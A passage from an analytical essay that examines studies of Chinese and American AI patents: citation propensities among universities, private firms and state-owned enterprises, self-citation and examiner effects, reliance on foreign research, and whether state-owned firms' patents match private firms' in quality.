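| Enterprises | Non-AI | 0.458 | 0.542 |

The American institutions' score of 0.898 is not directly comparable with the Chinese institutions' 0.596, because the neutral score is 0.5 in the American table and 0.333 in the Chinese one, but ratios can be compared. American research institutions cite their own group's AI patents 8.8 times as readily as those of enterprises. Chinese institutions cite their own group's 3.5 times as readily as those of private firms and 2.6 times as readily as those of SOEs, so their ratio for enterprises as a whole must lie between the two. By this measure, American universities are much more inward-looking than Chinese ones, as the paper says.

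Relative to the number of patents available, American companies draw more on universities than Chinese private firms do. American enterprises score 0.475 for research institutions, which is close to neutral. Chinese private firms score only 0.312 in a comparison limited to research institutions and private firms. These figures don't fit the other half of the ivory tower description, that companies take little notice of university patents.

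In raw citation counts, American universities are probably even less isolated from industry. Lerner and colleagues report that universities received just 2.55% of the US patents applied for between 2000 and 2018 and granted to American owners. If their share in AI is similar, the propensities imply that about 81% of American universities' citations go to enterprises. Enterprises would also make more than four-fifths of the citations that university patents receive, assuming that both groups make about as many citations per patent. Universities can strongly prefer academic patents and still cite mostly industrial ones, because there are so many more industrial patents to cite.

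### Organisations that cite themselves

Companies and universities often cite their own earlier patents. These citations raise their group's score for citing itself, but they don't show whether its members learn from one another. Fang and colleagues don't mention removing such citations.

Sun (2016), in *Essays on Using the IP System to Promote Innovation and Economic Growth*, collected about 12 million citations to US patents granted between 2001 and 2009. About 12% were self-citations, in which the same owner held both the citing and the cited patent.

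The effect of 12% depends heavily on the size of the group. Suppose a group owns a share *s* of all patents, and its members make a share *σ* of their citations to their own organisation's patents. They spread the rest over everyone's patents without any preference. The group will then appear to favour its own patents by a ratio of:

1 + σ / [s(1 − σ)]

If *s* is small, even a few self-citations make the group look very inward. The next table applies the 12% to all the groups. The Chinese shares are rough guesses based on research institutions' share of AI patent applications and an assumed 10% share for SOEs.

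| Group | Assumed share of patents | Ratio from self-citation alone | Actual ratio for AI patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US research institutions | 2.55% | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| US enterprises | 97.45% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Chinese research institutions | 25% | 1.5 | 2.6 to 3.5 |
| POEs | 65% | 1.2 | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| SOEs | 10% | 2.4 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

Self-citation could therefore explain all of the SOEs' apparent preference for SOEs and most of the American universities' high ratio. Removing self-citations at the 12% rate lowers the ratio from 8.8 to about 3.2 for American institutions and from about 3.3 to 2.6 for Chinese ones, which eliminates most of the contrast between the two countries.

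Universities may cite themselves less than companies do, however. If they did so at half the rate, the ratios would be 6.0 and 2.9, still clearly different. American universities are probably more inward-looking than Chinese ones, but the size of the gap won't be reliable until someone removes the self-citations and recalculates it.

The private firms' row is less sensitive to self-citation because the group is large. With the same assumed shares, about 24% of private firms' citations would have to be to their own patents for them to treat SOEs and other private firms equally. The figure would have to be 37% for them to treat the whole state sector and other private firms equally.

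Self-citations are harder to remove in China than in the United States. Lerner and colleagues, who list many different names for the computer maker Lenovo alone, found that Chinese companies file patents under their subsidiaries' names even more often than American ones do. If one of State Grid's provincial companies cites another, a simple comparison of names would count the citation as one SOE learning from a different one.

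### Citations that examiners add

The argument about profit-seeking firms assumes that the firms choose what to cite, but patent examiners added about 40% of all citations in Sun's American data. The share is much higher at the European Patent Office.

No comparable share is available for Chinese AI patents. It may well be high, because Chinese applicants add few citations themselves. Huang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Technology and Innovation in China*, studied both kinds of citation in Chinese patents and found that foreign applicants supplied far more citations per patent than Chinese applicants, and that both numbers fell year after year.

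Economists disagree about whether examiners' or applicants' citations are more informative. Some favor examiners' citations because examiners are experts and applicants might deliberately omit the most important patent. Sun found in two tests that applicants' citations were more informative. They predicted patent renewals much better than examiners' citations did, and a renewal suggests that the owner thinks a patent is worth its fees. Patents first cited by an applicant also went on to receive more citations from later applicants than patents first cited by an examiner. If examiners were identifying important inventions that industry had overlooked, one would expect later applicants to cite them.

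Examiners' citations probably make the three groups look more open to each other than they are, because examiners search for relevant patents and have little reason to care who owns them. Sun's figures on location are a rough guide. Excluding self-citations, 61% of applicants' citations stayed within one country, compared with 46% of examiners'.

Under the Chinese shares assumed above, the state sector owns 35% of AI patents and receives 22% of private firms' citations. If examiners added 40% of those citations without regard to ownership, only 13% of the citations that private firms chose themselves would go to the state sector. This is an extreme case, since examiners work within a technical field and some fields are mostly private. Still, private inventors' preference for citing private patents could be quite a bit stronger than the table suggests.

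### Differences between fields

Patents mostly cite other patents on similar subjects. In Sun's data, between 40% and 61% of citations stayed within the same technology class, depending on who added them and whether they were self-citations. Since private firms, universities and SOEs are strongest in different subfields, each group would cite itself more than expected from its size even if nobody considered ownership when choosing citations.

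Differences between fields have a modest effect unless the groups specialise a great deal. In a hypothetical case with two fields of equal size, private firms own 80% of the patents in one and 50% in the other. If every citation stayed within its field and was made regardless of ownership, private firms would seem to favour private patents by about 1.2 to 1. If only half of the citations stayed within their field, the ratio would be under 1.1. The actual ratios for private firms are 1.5 and 2.2, so field differences on this scale explain only a small part of them. But if private firms owned 95% of the patents in one field and 35% in the other, the ratio could reach 2.

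Field differences could also explain why private firms cite SOEs as much as they do. A private company that makes equipment for power stations will cite State Grid because both work on the same problems, and a broad category such as planning and control will contain many such companies. These citations would still reflect real use of SOE technology, but they would be weak evidence that SOEs contribute to language models or image recognition.

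Fang and colleagues' figures don't control for this. Economists usually do so by comparing patent pairs linked by a citation with matched pairs that aren't. A well-known American study from 1993 compared the locations of such pairs to test whether inventors learn more from people nearby. The same method would work for ownership. For every patent that a private firm cites, one could pick another of the same age and field that it didn't cite, and check which of the two is more likely to belong to an SOE.

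### Sparse and recent data

Chinese patents receive few citations. Lerner and colleagues find an average of 2.2 for those at least ten years old, while American patents receive about 13.2 in the ten years after publication. The Chinese figure counts only citations from other Chinese invention patents and includes applications that CNIPA never granted, so the real gap is probably somewhat smaller. But it is still large enough to mean that most of what Chinese inventors learn from each other is not recorded in citations. For example, patent citations don't show what an engineer learns at Tsinghua and takes to Baidu, or learns from a university's paper instead of its patent.

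Differences in patent age can also distort the comparison. Citations to Chinese patents peak about five years after publication, and 28% of the AI patents in the dataset date from 2023, its final year. Those patents count toward their owners' share of all patents before they can receive many citations. If private firms, or any other group, account for an unusually large part of the recent growth, their patents will seem less popular than they are. Fang and colleagues correct for this when measuring citations between countries by counting only patents from before the citing year, but they don't describe any such correction for the three owner groups.

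Some citations may also be missing from the data. Chinese patents tend to cite an earlier invention's published application rather than the granted patent, so Lerner and colleagues had to link the two versions to get a correct count. Fang and colleagues took their citations from the same source, Google Patents, but don't mention this step. Skipping it would lower every group's citation count, but it would distort the propensities only if it affected one group more than the others.

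Foreign companies could have a larger effect. Firms such as Microsoft and Samsung supply many more citations than Chinese applicants do, so if the private group includes them, part of the private firms' row would reflect what foreign engineers cite.

The paper gives no margins of error for its propensities. The main uncertainty is how far the results depend on a few large owners and on how the study classifies them. State Grid could dominate the SOE figures, and moving Hikvision from one group to the other would change two rows and two columns of the table. Recalculating the table without each of the largest owners in turn would show how much the results depend on any one of them. Random noise is unlikely to matter as much. Even if SOEs had made only 50,000 citations, the standard error on a citation share of 10% would be about a tenth of a percentage point, assuming each citation is independent.

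### Do firms follow universities into new fields?

A test by Zeng and colleagues avoids citations altogether. It asks whether companies start filing more AI patents in a technology class after research institutions have done so. The classes come from the international patent classification, in which G16H, for example, is healthcare informatics. For each class and year, they counted the AI patent applications from enterprises, research institutions and individuals. They then fitted this model:

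expected enterprise applications in year *t* = exp(β₁R(t−1) + β₂R(t−2) + β₃R(t−3) + class effect + year effect)

R is the number of applications from research institutions in the same class. The class effect allows for some classes always having more applications than others, and the year effect allows for the general growth in AI patenting. As a check, they reran the model with individuals' applications in place of research institutions'.

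| Applications filed | Coefficient for research institutions | Coefficient for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| One year earlier | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |
| Two years earlier | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |
| Three years earlier | −0.0001 | −0.0005 |

The research institutions' coefficients for one and two years earlier are statistically significant. An extra 100 applications from research institutions in a class go with about 6% more enterprise applications in each of the next two years. In an average class, doubling research institutions' applications for one year would therefore go with roughly four more enterprise applications in each of the next two years, a small but not negligible effect.

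Zeng and colleagues interpret the pattern as technology spreading from universities to industry. This is plausible, but the order of events would be the same if both groups were responding to one breakthrough and universities were quicker to file. A new method for analysing medical scans, for example, might interest academics at once, while companies wait until they have a product to protect. The class and year effects don't rule this out, because the breakthrough affects one class at one time.

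The model also leaves out companies' own earlier applications. If a class is growing quickly among companies and universities alike, last year's university applications will predict this year's company applications even if neither group pays attention to the other. A useful further test would be whether companies' applications predict those of research institutions. If they did so equally well, there would be little reason to think that ideas flow mainly from universities to companies.

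The comparison with individuals is meant to deal with general trends of this kind, and it helps a little. If every type of applicant were following the growth of each class, individuals' patents should predict enterprises' patents too. Those from one and two years earlier don't, but the coefficient for three years earlier is negative and highly significant. Taken at face value, it means that 100 extra applications from individuals lead companies to file about 5% fewer three years later, which is hard to explain. More likely, individuals are active in older classes that companies are leaving, in which case the coefficient reflects trends within classes that the model was supposed to exclude. Individuals also file far fewer applications than research institutions do, so they are a poor stand-in for universities.

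A smaller problem is that the note to the results describes the standard errors as allowing for similarities within firms, but the data cover technology classes, not firms. The description may have been copied from another table by mistake. Without knowing how the standard errors were calculated, one can't be sure how statistically significant the coefficients are.

Zeng and colleagues offer further evidence from biology and medicine, the subjects in which academic papers on AI grew fastest between 2016 and 2022. Over the same period, AI patents in bioinformatics and healthcare informatics grew by about 54% a year, compared with 31% for other classes in the same section of the patent classification. Again, this is what one would expect if academic research leads to patents. But the evidence involves only two classes, and the period includes the Covid-19 pandemic, which gave both companies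 and universities strong reasons to work on medical software.

Even if universities do lead, the test can't show which type of company follows them, because it doesn't separate private firms from SOEs. Running the model separately for each type would show whether private firms use university research more than their low propensity to cite it suggests.

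## How much does each group draw on foreign knowledge?

Chinese AI patents cite American patents at a rising rate, and Fang and colleagues (2026) conclude that Chinese AI inventors rely heavily on American technology. But the scientific ideas in Chinese patents increasingly match research papers written in China, and Ziyu Chen and Christopher Esposito conclude in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) that restricting access to American science will slow China less and less. Both sets of results can be right, mainly because only Fang and colleagues adjust for how much each country has produced. There is much less evidence on whether private firms, SOEs and research institutions differ in how much they draw on foreign knowledge.

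### Citations to American patents

Fang and colleagues took their measure from Han, Jiang and Mei (2022), in *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling, Innovation, and Firm Performance*, who wanted to know whether the two countries' technologies were drifting apart. For Chinese patents in a given year:

p = (citations to US patents / number of US patents) / (citations to Chinese patents / number of Chinese patents)

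The patent counts include all patents each office granted before that year. A value of 1 means Chinese patents cite the average US patent as often as the average Chinese one, and a value of 0.5 means they cite it half as often.

Fang and colleagues find that p has risen since about 2005, both in AI and in other technologies, and that it is higher in AI. The difference is largest in fields that depend on algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware. In the other direction, American AI patents cite Chinese patents less readily than other American patents do. (The starting date is approximate, because most Chinese patents from 2003 to 2006 lack citation data.)

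The value of p can be low even while it is rising. Han and colleagues average p for Chinese patents citing American ones and American patents citing Chinese ones. Their results for the first two decades of the century imply an average of only 0.07 across all technologies, so the Chinese value could not have averaged more than 0.14, even if American patents had never cited Chinese ones. The equivalent average for the United States and the European Union is 0.49.

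The rise also doesn't mean that American patents make up a growing share of what Chinese inventors cite. Here is an invented example:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| US patents available | 5 million | 7 million |
| Chinese patents available | 1 million | 5 million |
| Share of citations to US patents | 20% | 15% |
| Share of citations to Chinese patents | 80% | 85% |
| p | 0.05 | 0.13 |

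The American share of citations falls by a quarter, yet p more than doubles, because the number of Chinese patents grows fivefold while their share of citations rises only slightly. Something similar probably happened in practice. Boeing and colleagues find, without adjusting for size, that the share of Chinese inventors' citations going to patents registered abroad fell steadily from 2000 to 2019. Stanford SCCEI's description of a "deepening technological dependency" on the United States is true of the rate per available patent but probably not of the overall mix of sources.

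Worthless patents could also raise p. If Chinese firms file thousands of patents that nobody cites, the average Chinese patent receives fewer citations, and American patents look more heavily cited by comparison. Han and colleagues checked for this by keeping only Chinese patents whose owners had renewed them at least three times, and the trends were similar.

### Is AI really more dependent?

The comparison between AI and other technologies is more reliable than the trend, because both use the same patent totals in any given year and the totals cancel out. But those totals include patents of every kind, and AI inventors mostly need AI patents. In 2014, AI made up 15% of US grants and 3% of Chinese ones, so a Chinese inventor who cited only AI patents from that year, regardless of country, would have scored 5 instead of 1. By the end of 2022, AI made up about 11% of the US collection and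 10% of the Chinese one, and the same inventor would have scored about 1.1. The greater supply of American AI patents could therefore explain much of the difference in the early years, but hardly any of it by 2023.

AI also looks more dependent partly because Fang and colleagues compare it with a non-AI group that includes building, farming and road construction, where Han and colleagues find that China and the United States cite each other least. Among ten high-technology fields, Han and colleagues find that China depended most on the United States in pharmaceuticals, semiconductors, software and smartphones. Neural networks, the basis of most modern AI, were among the fields with the weakest links in both directions. Chinese AI may well draw more on American patents than the average Chinese technology does, but less than some other advanced industries do.

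Another problem is that the measure classifies each patent by the office that granted it, not by its owner's nationality. If a Beijing start-up cites one of Huawei's US patents, the citation counts as reliance on America. Owners from outside the United States received about 55% of US patents by the late 2010s, according to Boeing and colleagues. In China, Microsoft, IBM and Google are among the ten largest holders of language-processing patents, and overseas applicants mostly cite foreign patents. Han and colleagues found similar trends when they kept only Chinese-owned patents in China and American-owned patents in the United States, but they tested all technologies together. Fang and colleagues report no such check for AI.

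The relationship has become less one-sided over time. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) extends the data to 2021 and subtracts the American value of p from the Chinese one. This difference peaked around 2009 and has shrunk since, although the two countries' patents cite each other more than before. American inventors' use of Chinese patents must therefore have grown faster than Chinese inventors' use of American ones.

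### Matching patents to research papers

Chen and Esposito trace inventions to scientific papers by looking for wording that the patents and papers share. They do not use citations, because Chinese patents' citations to papers are patchy before 2010 and favour papers in Chinese.

The researchers search English machine translations of patent titles and abstracts for phrases from a dictionary of 27 million scientific phrases. For each phrase they find, they identify every earlier paper that uses it in its title or abstract, leaving out papers in minor journals. They then divide the credit for the phrase equally among those papers and assign each paper to the country where its last author works. Suppose a patent mentions "convolutional neural network", a standard technique for analysing images, and 1,000 earlier papers use the phrase. If 300 are Chinese and 200 are American, China gets 30% of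 the credit and the United States 20%.

This method links 6.4 million Chinese patents to 38 million papers. China's share of the credit rose from 1% for patents filed in 2000 to 26% for those filed in 2025, while the American share fell from 32% to 17%. China's share passed the American share in 2021. The term "self-reliance" overstates this result, because China's share is still a minority and countries other than China and the United States account for 57%.

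China's lead is bigger for more specific matches. For combinations of four or more phrases, which point to a much narrower body of research, China gets 41% and the United States 12%. China also leads in the journals with the highest citation rates, but only by 27% to 22%.

AI follows the general pattern. Chen and Esposito used a language model to sort patent classes into eleven technology areas that the US government considers critical. By 2025, phrases in Chinese AI patents were more likely to appear in Chinese papers than in American ones. Across the eleven areas, American papers kept a small lead only in biotechnology, quantum technology and high-performance computing. Chen and Esposito's AI category, like Fang and colleagues', is broad. It includes driver-assistance systems, drones and automatic control of drilling.

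These shares depend heavily on how much each country publishes. China's credit for a phrase is its share of the papers that use it, so the figure would rise as Chinese laboratories published more, even if inventors' reading habits never changed. Other researchers have checked the method against surveys of research managers and found that shared phrases indicate which ideas a company uses. Shared phrases are good evidence that a patent draws on an idea, but they can't show whether the inventor learned it from a paper written in Shanghai or Boston.

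The data also omit recent research. The papers come from a January 2024 snapshot, so a patent filed in 2025 has no matches with research from the previous year. This is a large omission because AI changes so quickly.

### Producing science and originating it

A country can publish thousands of papers on an idea that came from somewhere else. To separate the two, Chen and Esposito also identified the first paper to use each phrase. These are the results for patents filed in 2025:

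| Age of the phrase | First used in the United States | First used in China |
|---|---|---|
| More than ten years | 41% | 3% |
| Ten years or less | 12% | 46% |

The figures for older phrases have hardly changed since 2000. For newer phrases, the American share was 21% in 2000 and the Chinese share was 7%, but China took the lead in 2017.

The median phrase in Chinese patents is about 43 years old. If one phrase in ten were new, about 7% of all phrases would have originated in China and 38% in the United States, based on the table. Chinese inventors can now find most of the ideas behind these phrases in Chinese papers, so their access would be hard to cut off, but the ideas are still largely from abroad.

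The 46% for new phrases is probably the least reliable figure in the study. Chinese scientists may prefer certain English expressions, and machine translation may produce the same expressions from Chinese patents. Such a phrase would seem to originate in China even if Americans had described the idea earlier in other words. Chen and Esposito tested for this using inventions patented in both countries. China's share of the credit was 23% using the translated text of the Chinese patents and 21% using the original English text of the American ones, so the problem is small overall. But that test covers phrases of all ages and measures who produced the papers, not who used a phrase first. Chen and Esposito also don't break down the origin of phrases by field, so it is unclear whether the newest ideas in Chinese AI patents come mainly from China.

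Both 2026 findings can hold for the same invention. A company might patent a camera system, describe it in terms common in Chinese journals, and cite an earlier Google patent on a similar product. Chen and Esposito would credit much of the science to China, while Fang and colleagues would count a citation to the United States.

American restrictions may even increase the use of foreign science. The US government's Entity List limits listed companies' access to American technology. In BIMSA's *Chinese Firms Are Increasingly Leveraging Science for Innovation* (2025), the abstract of a talk at a Beijing mathematics institute, Yanbo Wang reports that companies used more of both Chinese and foreign research, which anyone can read, after they were put on the list.

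People who have trained or worked abroad also bring foreign knowledge to China, though perhaps less than one might expect. Lerner and colleagues find that fewer than one in ten Chinese patents in critical technologies involve an inventor who trained or worked in the United States.

### Differences between owners

Boeing and colleagues find that the foreign share of citations fell for every type of domestic applicant, including private firms, SOEs, universities and research institutes, and that all of them cited private Chinese firms more. The shift began long before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. In a later analysis based on the wording of patents, Boeing and colleagues estimate that the share of Chinese patents that influenced Chinese invention more than American patents did rose from about 30% in 2000 to just under 60% in 2010, then levelled off.

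Han and colleagues compared SOEs directly with private firms and found little difference in how the two groups' links with American technology changed over time. But they included only publicly listed companies, which leaves out universities, Huawei and State Grid's parent company. Their comparison, like that of Boeing and colleagues, covers all technologies, not just AI.

Chen and Esposito looked at fourteen large organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, State Grid, Tsinghua University and Zhejiang University. By 2025, phrases in the patents of all fourteen were more likely to appear in Chinese papers than in American ones. The overall result therefore doesn't come only from obscure applicants, but we can learn little about ownership from these cases. They label only State Grid as state-owned, and they chose the fourteen as illustrations, not as a representative sample. They also chart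 each organisation separately and don't test for differences between types of owner.

Even a clear difference between State Grid and Tencent would be hard to interpret. If China publishes an especially large share of the world's papers on power grids, State Grid will look more self-reliant than Tencent even if its engineers have no greater preference for Chinese research. A joint patent also counts towards every organisation that owns it, so patents State Grid and Tsinghua own jointly make the two look more alike.

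There is more evidence on how much foreigners draw on the inventions of different Chinese owners than on how much those owners draw on foreign knowledge. *AI Supremacy*, a student thesis from the University of Gothenburg, analyses 915,891 AI patents from 2000 to 2023. Compared with American companies' patents, Chinese universities' patents received 45% fewer citations from abroad and Chinese firms' patents 25% fewer. The universities therefore received about 26% fewer foreign citations than the Chinese firms did. When citations from all countries are counted, Chinese universities' patents do as well as American companies', so a large part of their citations must come from within China.

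The thesis attributes this to citation inflation and a patent bubble driven by official incentives. That may be part of it, but foreign inventors and examiners are also less likely to come across a patent that exists only in Chinese. Huawei and Tencent file many patents abroad. If universities do so less often, they would receive fewer foreign citations even for equally good inventions. Because the thesis gives a single figure for Chinese firms, it can't show whether foreigners cite SOEs less than they cite private companies.

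For AI specifically, then, the most useful comparison is missing: how readily SOEs, private firms and research institutions each cite American patents. It would be easy to calculate, because the patent totals cancel out. For SOEs and private firms, it would be:

(SOEs' citations to US patents / SOEs' citations to Chinese patents) / (private firms' citations to US patents / private firms' citations to Chinese patents)

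A result below 1 would mean that SOEs rely less on American patents than private firms do. Fang and colleagues already have data on owner types and citations, but they would first need to exclude foreign-owned companies and owners' citations to their own patents, because both could distort this comparison too.

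## Are state-owned firms' inventions as good as private firms'?

SOEs' inventions may well be as good as private firms' on average, but SOEs have spent much more on research per patent. The evidence covers all technologies together, and much of it dates from before 2010. Fang and colleagues estimate how much investors value AI patents, but their published results don't separate SOEs from private firms.

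### Why ownership might matter

A founder who owns part of a company gains directly if an invention makes money, while an SOE manager gains mainly through promotion, often to a government post. The manager may have moved on before a ten-year research project produces results. SASAC, which oversees the big central SOEs, tries to correct for this with annual targets that cover research spending as well as profit, but managers can meet a spending target whether or not the research produces anything useful.

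SOEs also have easier access to money. Wei, Xie and Zhang (2016), in *From "Made in China" to "Innovated in China"*, report that SOEs receive cheap bank loans and larger subsidies, relative to sales, than private firms. This funding can sustain good projects that progress slowly, but it can also keep bad ones going. The economists Qi and Kotz argue that SOEs can speed up technical progress by investing in riskier areas of technology. They find that a larger share of SOEs in a region is associated with faster long-run growth, but regional growth is only indirect evidence about inventions.

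Many SOEs face little competition, so they can survive without inventing anything, but a company that is sure of its market can expect to recover the cost of its research. State ownership may also protect inventions from theft. *Intellectual Property Rights Protection, Ownership, and Innovation* (Fang, Lerner and Wu, 2016) describes this as one of two competing views. On this view, SOEs should lead where courts protect patents badly, because they can turn to their government owners for help and judges often favour them. The other view is that private owners have the stronger incentive to invent, provided that the courts let them keep the profits.

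State Grid runs a power network that serves more than a billion people, which gives its engineers data and problems that few private companies have. But the government limits what SOEs can spend on wages, so they may struggle to hire the AI engineers that Tencent and Baidu also want.

### Patents per yuan of research

Wei and colleagues matched patents to an annual survey of industrial firms, which covers all SOEs and any private firm with sales above 5 million yuan. They counted a firm as state-owned if the state held at least half of its shares. For 2005 to 2007, they could compare patents with research spending:

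| Type of firm | Patents per 10 million yuan of research | Research spending per patent |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned | 2.2 | 4.5 million yuan |
| Private | 6.5 | 1.5 million yuan |
| Foreign-invested | 7.6 | 1.3 million yuan |

Part of the gap comes from size, because large firms of every type obtain fewer patents per yuan than small ones, and SOEs tend to be large. But when Wei and colleagues sorted the firms into ten groups by sales, private and foreign firms still obtained more patents per yuan than SOEs in most groups. They also followed individual firms over time and found that extra research spending produced a smaller increase in patents at SOEs.

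These figures measure the number of patents, and they appear to include utility models and designs as well as invention patents. SOEs used their money equally well only if their average patent was worth about three times as much as a private firm's (6.5 / 2.2 = 2.95).

Some evidence suggests that SOE patents were worth more. *China's rising IQ (Innovation Quotient) and growth*, a journal article on Chinese firms from 1998 to 2007, finds that a given percentage increase in patents was associated with a larger rise in productivity at SOEs than at private firms, especially after the state reformed its SOEs. SOEs may have patented less often but chosen more useful inventions to patent. It is unclear whether the difference was close to three to one.

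Productivity is also a questionable measure for SOEs, because it can reflect their privileges. *Ownership and Non-Neutral Technological Change* (2026), a study of Chinese privatisations, finds that non-state firms use capital and labour more productively than SOEs do, but that SOEs are the most productive users of materials. The likely reason is that officials give SOEs preferential access to supplies. If the SOEs with the best access also file the most patents, their patents will seem to raise productivity more than they do.

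### What happens when the state sells a firm?

SOEs and private firms differ in so many ways that a simple comparison can't isolate the effect of ownership. Fang, Lerner and Wu therefore studied the same firms before and after the state sold them. Their main sample contains 898 privatisations, most of them between 2002 and 2006. For each firm they calculated a patent stock, which loses 15% of its value every year:

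this year's stock = 0.85 × last year's stock + new patents

New patents are those the firm applied for during the year and later received, including utility models. The researchers divided the firms by how well local courts protected patents, using a survey of judges, lawyers and executives in 66 cities.

| Firms | Average stock in the five years before sale | Average stock in the five years after | Increase |
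|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.416 | 1.495 | 3.6 times |
| In cities with strong protection | 0.579 | 2.474 | 4.3 times |
| In cities with weak protection | 0.177 | 0.528 | 3.0 times |

The first row is weaker evidence for privatisation than it looks, because patenting was growing quickly throughout China. According to Boeing and colleagues, the number of invention patents that the patent office granted grew by 23.5% a year between 2000 and 2018. The midpoints of the two five-year periods are about six years apart, and six years of growth at that rate gives an increase of 3.5 times. (The trend for existing firms was probably slower, since some of the national growth came from organisations that had never patented before.)

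The difference between cities is more informative. Patenting rose after privatisation both in cities with weak courts and in cities with better ones, and it rose more where the courts were better. If state ownership protected inventions better than the courts could, privatised firms should have done badly where courts were weak. The pattern holds when Fang, Lerner and Wu control for firm size, industry, province and local research subsidies, among other things. They report that a few hundred state takeovers of private firms support the same conclusions.

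The firms' own plans to innovate probably didn't cause their privatisation. Privatisation was a national policy to make the economy more efficient, and innovation became a priority only later. A search of official provincial newspapers from 2000 to 2013 found just 55 articles that mentioned both privatisation and innovation.

But the state chose which firms to sell, under the slogan "grasp the large, let go of the small". The unlisted firms in the study had average assets of 65 million yuan (about $8 million). Their experience is a poor guide to what would happen if the state sold State Grid or China Telecom.

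Fang, Lerner and Wu find that private firms' patents receive more citations from other patents than SOEs' patents do, and have a greater international presence. The citation result is hard to interpret because private firms prefer to cite other private firms, at least in recent data, and now file far more patents than SOEs. Their patents can therefore collect more citations even if they are no better.

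### Do later inventions follow SOE patents?

Boeing and colleagues get around this problem by comparing what patents say instead of what they cite. They used a language model to turn the abstract of each Chinese invention patent application from 1985 to 2019 into a list of 768 numbers, which lets them calculate how similar any two abstracts are. In the first version of their study, from 2024, they scored each patent like this:

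score = average similarity to patents from the next three years − average similarity to patents from the previous three years

A patent scores highly on one measure of quality if later patents resemble it and earlier ones don't. By this measure, private firms' patents were the best on average for most of the 2000s, but state-owned firms' patents were better between 2009 and 2013.

The average score for all patents also rose between 2010 and 2015, by an estimated 27.8% a year. Private firms contributed 12.0 percentage points of that growth, and SOEs contributed 1.3. SOEs' patents had a higher average score, but a group's contribution also depends on how many patents it files.

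However, Boeing and colleagues now call this scoring method "naive" and replaced it in a May 2025 revision. They had no theoretical reason for giving the two similarities equal weight. The old score also ignored competing patents, so a minor patent could score well because it resembled an influential one from the same year.

The new method looks at how the average patent in a narrow technology class changes over time. In simplified form:

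next average = *ρ* × current average + *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + error

Here *x*₁ is the list of numbers for the first patent, *p*₁ is that patent's importance, and *ρ* measures how much of the current average carries over. The researchers estimate the values of *p* that best explain where the class went next. (The full model also allows for the influence of American patents and of related technology classes.)

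Suppose one year's battery patents are split evenly between liquid and solid electrolytes, and most later patents use solid ones. That year's solid-electrolyte patents will tend to get positive scores and the liquid ones negative scores. The scores in any class and year therefore average about zero, and only comparisons between patents are meaningful.

The new method leaves little support for the claim that private firms drove a rise in quality after 2010. The overall average score is always near zero, so it can't rise, and the average among patents with positive scores has fallen over time. Boeing and colleagues attribute the fall partly to slower change within technologies and partly to crowding, since a single patent matters less when hundreds of others appear in the same class and year.

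SOEs do better in the revision. By 2005, their patents were more important on average than those of any other type of owner, including private firms, universities and research institutes. SOEs also had more than their share of breakthroughs, whether defined as the top 10% or the top 1% of patents. The averages compare patents only with others of the same class and year, so working in fast-moving fields can't by itself explain SOEs' lead.

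But in slides from August 2025, Boeing and colleagues report that the lead had disappeared by 2013. The old and new methods give different answers about who was ahead in the mid-2000s, but neither shows SOEs with an advantage after 2013, when most of China's growth in AI patenting took place.

Boeing and colleagues tested whether "importance" reflects quality, using data on firms from 1998 to 2007. Each extra patent in the top 2% for importance was associated with 0.40% higher productivity, compared with 0.14% for one in the top 2% for citations. The new score therefore has a stronger link to productivity than citations do, but the link is small, and it was no longer significant at the 99% level when they compared each firm with itself over time.

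Another possible problem is that the later patents include those filed by the same owner. If State Grid's engineers describe similar equipment in similar words every year, its earlier patents will seem to have influenced the later ones. Boeing and colleagues do find that each owner type's patents matter most to owners of the same type. But they also find that SOEs' patents tend to matter more to private firms than private firms' patents do to SOEs, which repetition within SOEs can't easily explain.

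### Subsidies and targets

All of these studies rely on patents, and Chinese governments have given organisations many reasons to apply for them besides having invented something. Local governments in nearly every province introduced patent subsidies from 1999 onwards. For example, if a city paid 2,000 yuan per application and filing cost 900 yuan, a company that wrote its own applications would make a profit on each one, even if the patent office rejected it. The company could make more by splitting one invention into several applications.

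Targets have a similar effect. Lerner and colleagues note that many of them seem to reward applications rather than granted patents, so a manager who has to report 50 applications by December can meet the target with 50 trivial ones.

Tax breaks give profitable private firms a reason to file weak patents too. A company that the government certifies as a high-tech enterprise pays corporate income tax at 15% instead of the usual 25%, and patents help it qualify. SOEs and universities may be more exposed to official targets, and private firms to tax incentives, so it isn't obvious whose patent counts are more inflated.

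Counting only granted patents doesn't remove all the weak ones. Boeing and colleagues cite research suggesting that heavy workloads and low pay may make Chinese examiners less careful. *China's rising IQ* finds that the link between patents and productivity weakened as provinces introduced subsidies, as one would expect if the subsidies led firms to patent less useful inventions.

More recent evidence on quality is reassuring, though it offers little information about SOEs. Lerner and colleagues studied technologies that the US Department of Defense considers critical, including AI, and found no decline in the quality of Chinese patents relative to American ones on four text-based measures. In *Forget DeepSeek. China's real 'Sputnik moment' is happening on campus*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that the share of these Chinese patents with "disruptive" technical language rose from under 2% in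 the early 1990s to 16% in 2022, versus roughly 20% of American patents.

But SOEs and government bodies hold only 4% of the Chinese patents in these fields. Even if none of theirs contained disruptive language, the share of other owners' patents that did would be just 16.7%, compared with 16% for the country as a whole. The national average can therefore look good regardless of the quality of SOEs' patents.

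The central government has since tried to remove the incentives for weak patents. In January 2021, the patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications by the end of June. They could still subsidise granted invention patents, up to half of the official fees, but had to reduce these payments every year and end them by 2025. The national five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 also changed the main patent target from all invention patents to "high-value" ones, with a goal of 12 per 10,000 people.

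This reform may do less for AI than for other fields. A patent can qualify as high-value in several ways, such as staying in force for more than ten years or belonging to a "strategic emerging industry". The official list of these industries includes AI, so even a trivial AI patent can count towards the target. This could encourage applicants to present ordinary software as AI.

The changes also came too late to affect most of the patents in the AI studies. Fang and colleagues' data end in 2023, when subsidies for granted patents were still being phased out, and many of the patents granted that year were filed before the reform.

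### What share prices reveal about AI patents

Fang and colleagues measured the value of AI patents with a method that Kogan and colleagues published in 2017, which estimates a patent's value from how much its owner's share price rises when the patent office grants it. They used existing estimates for American companies and made new ones for listed Chinese companies. In both countries, patents in all seven AI subfields were worth more on average than non-AI patents. In China, the difference was largest in language processing, knowledge processing and vision.

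In the original method, the value of a patent is:

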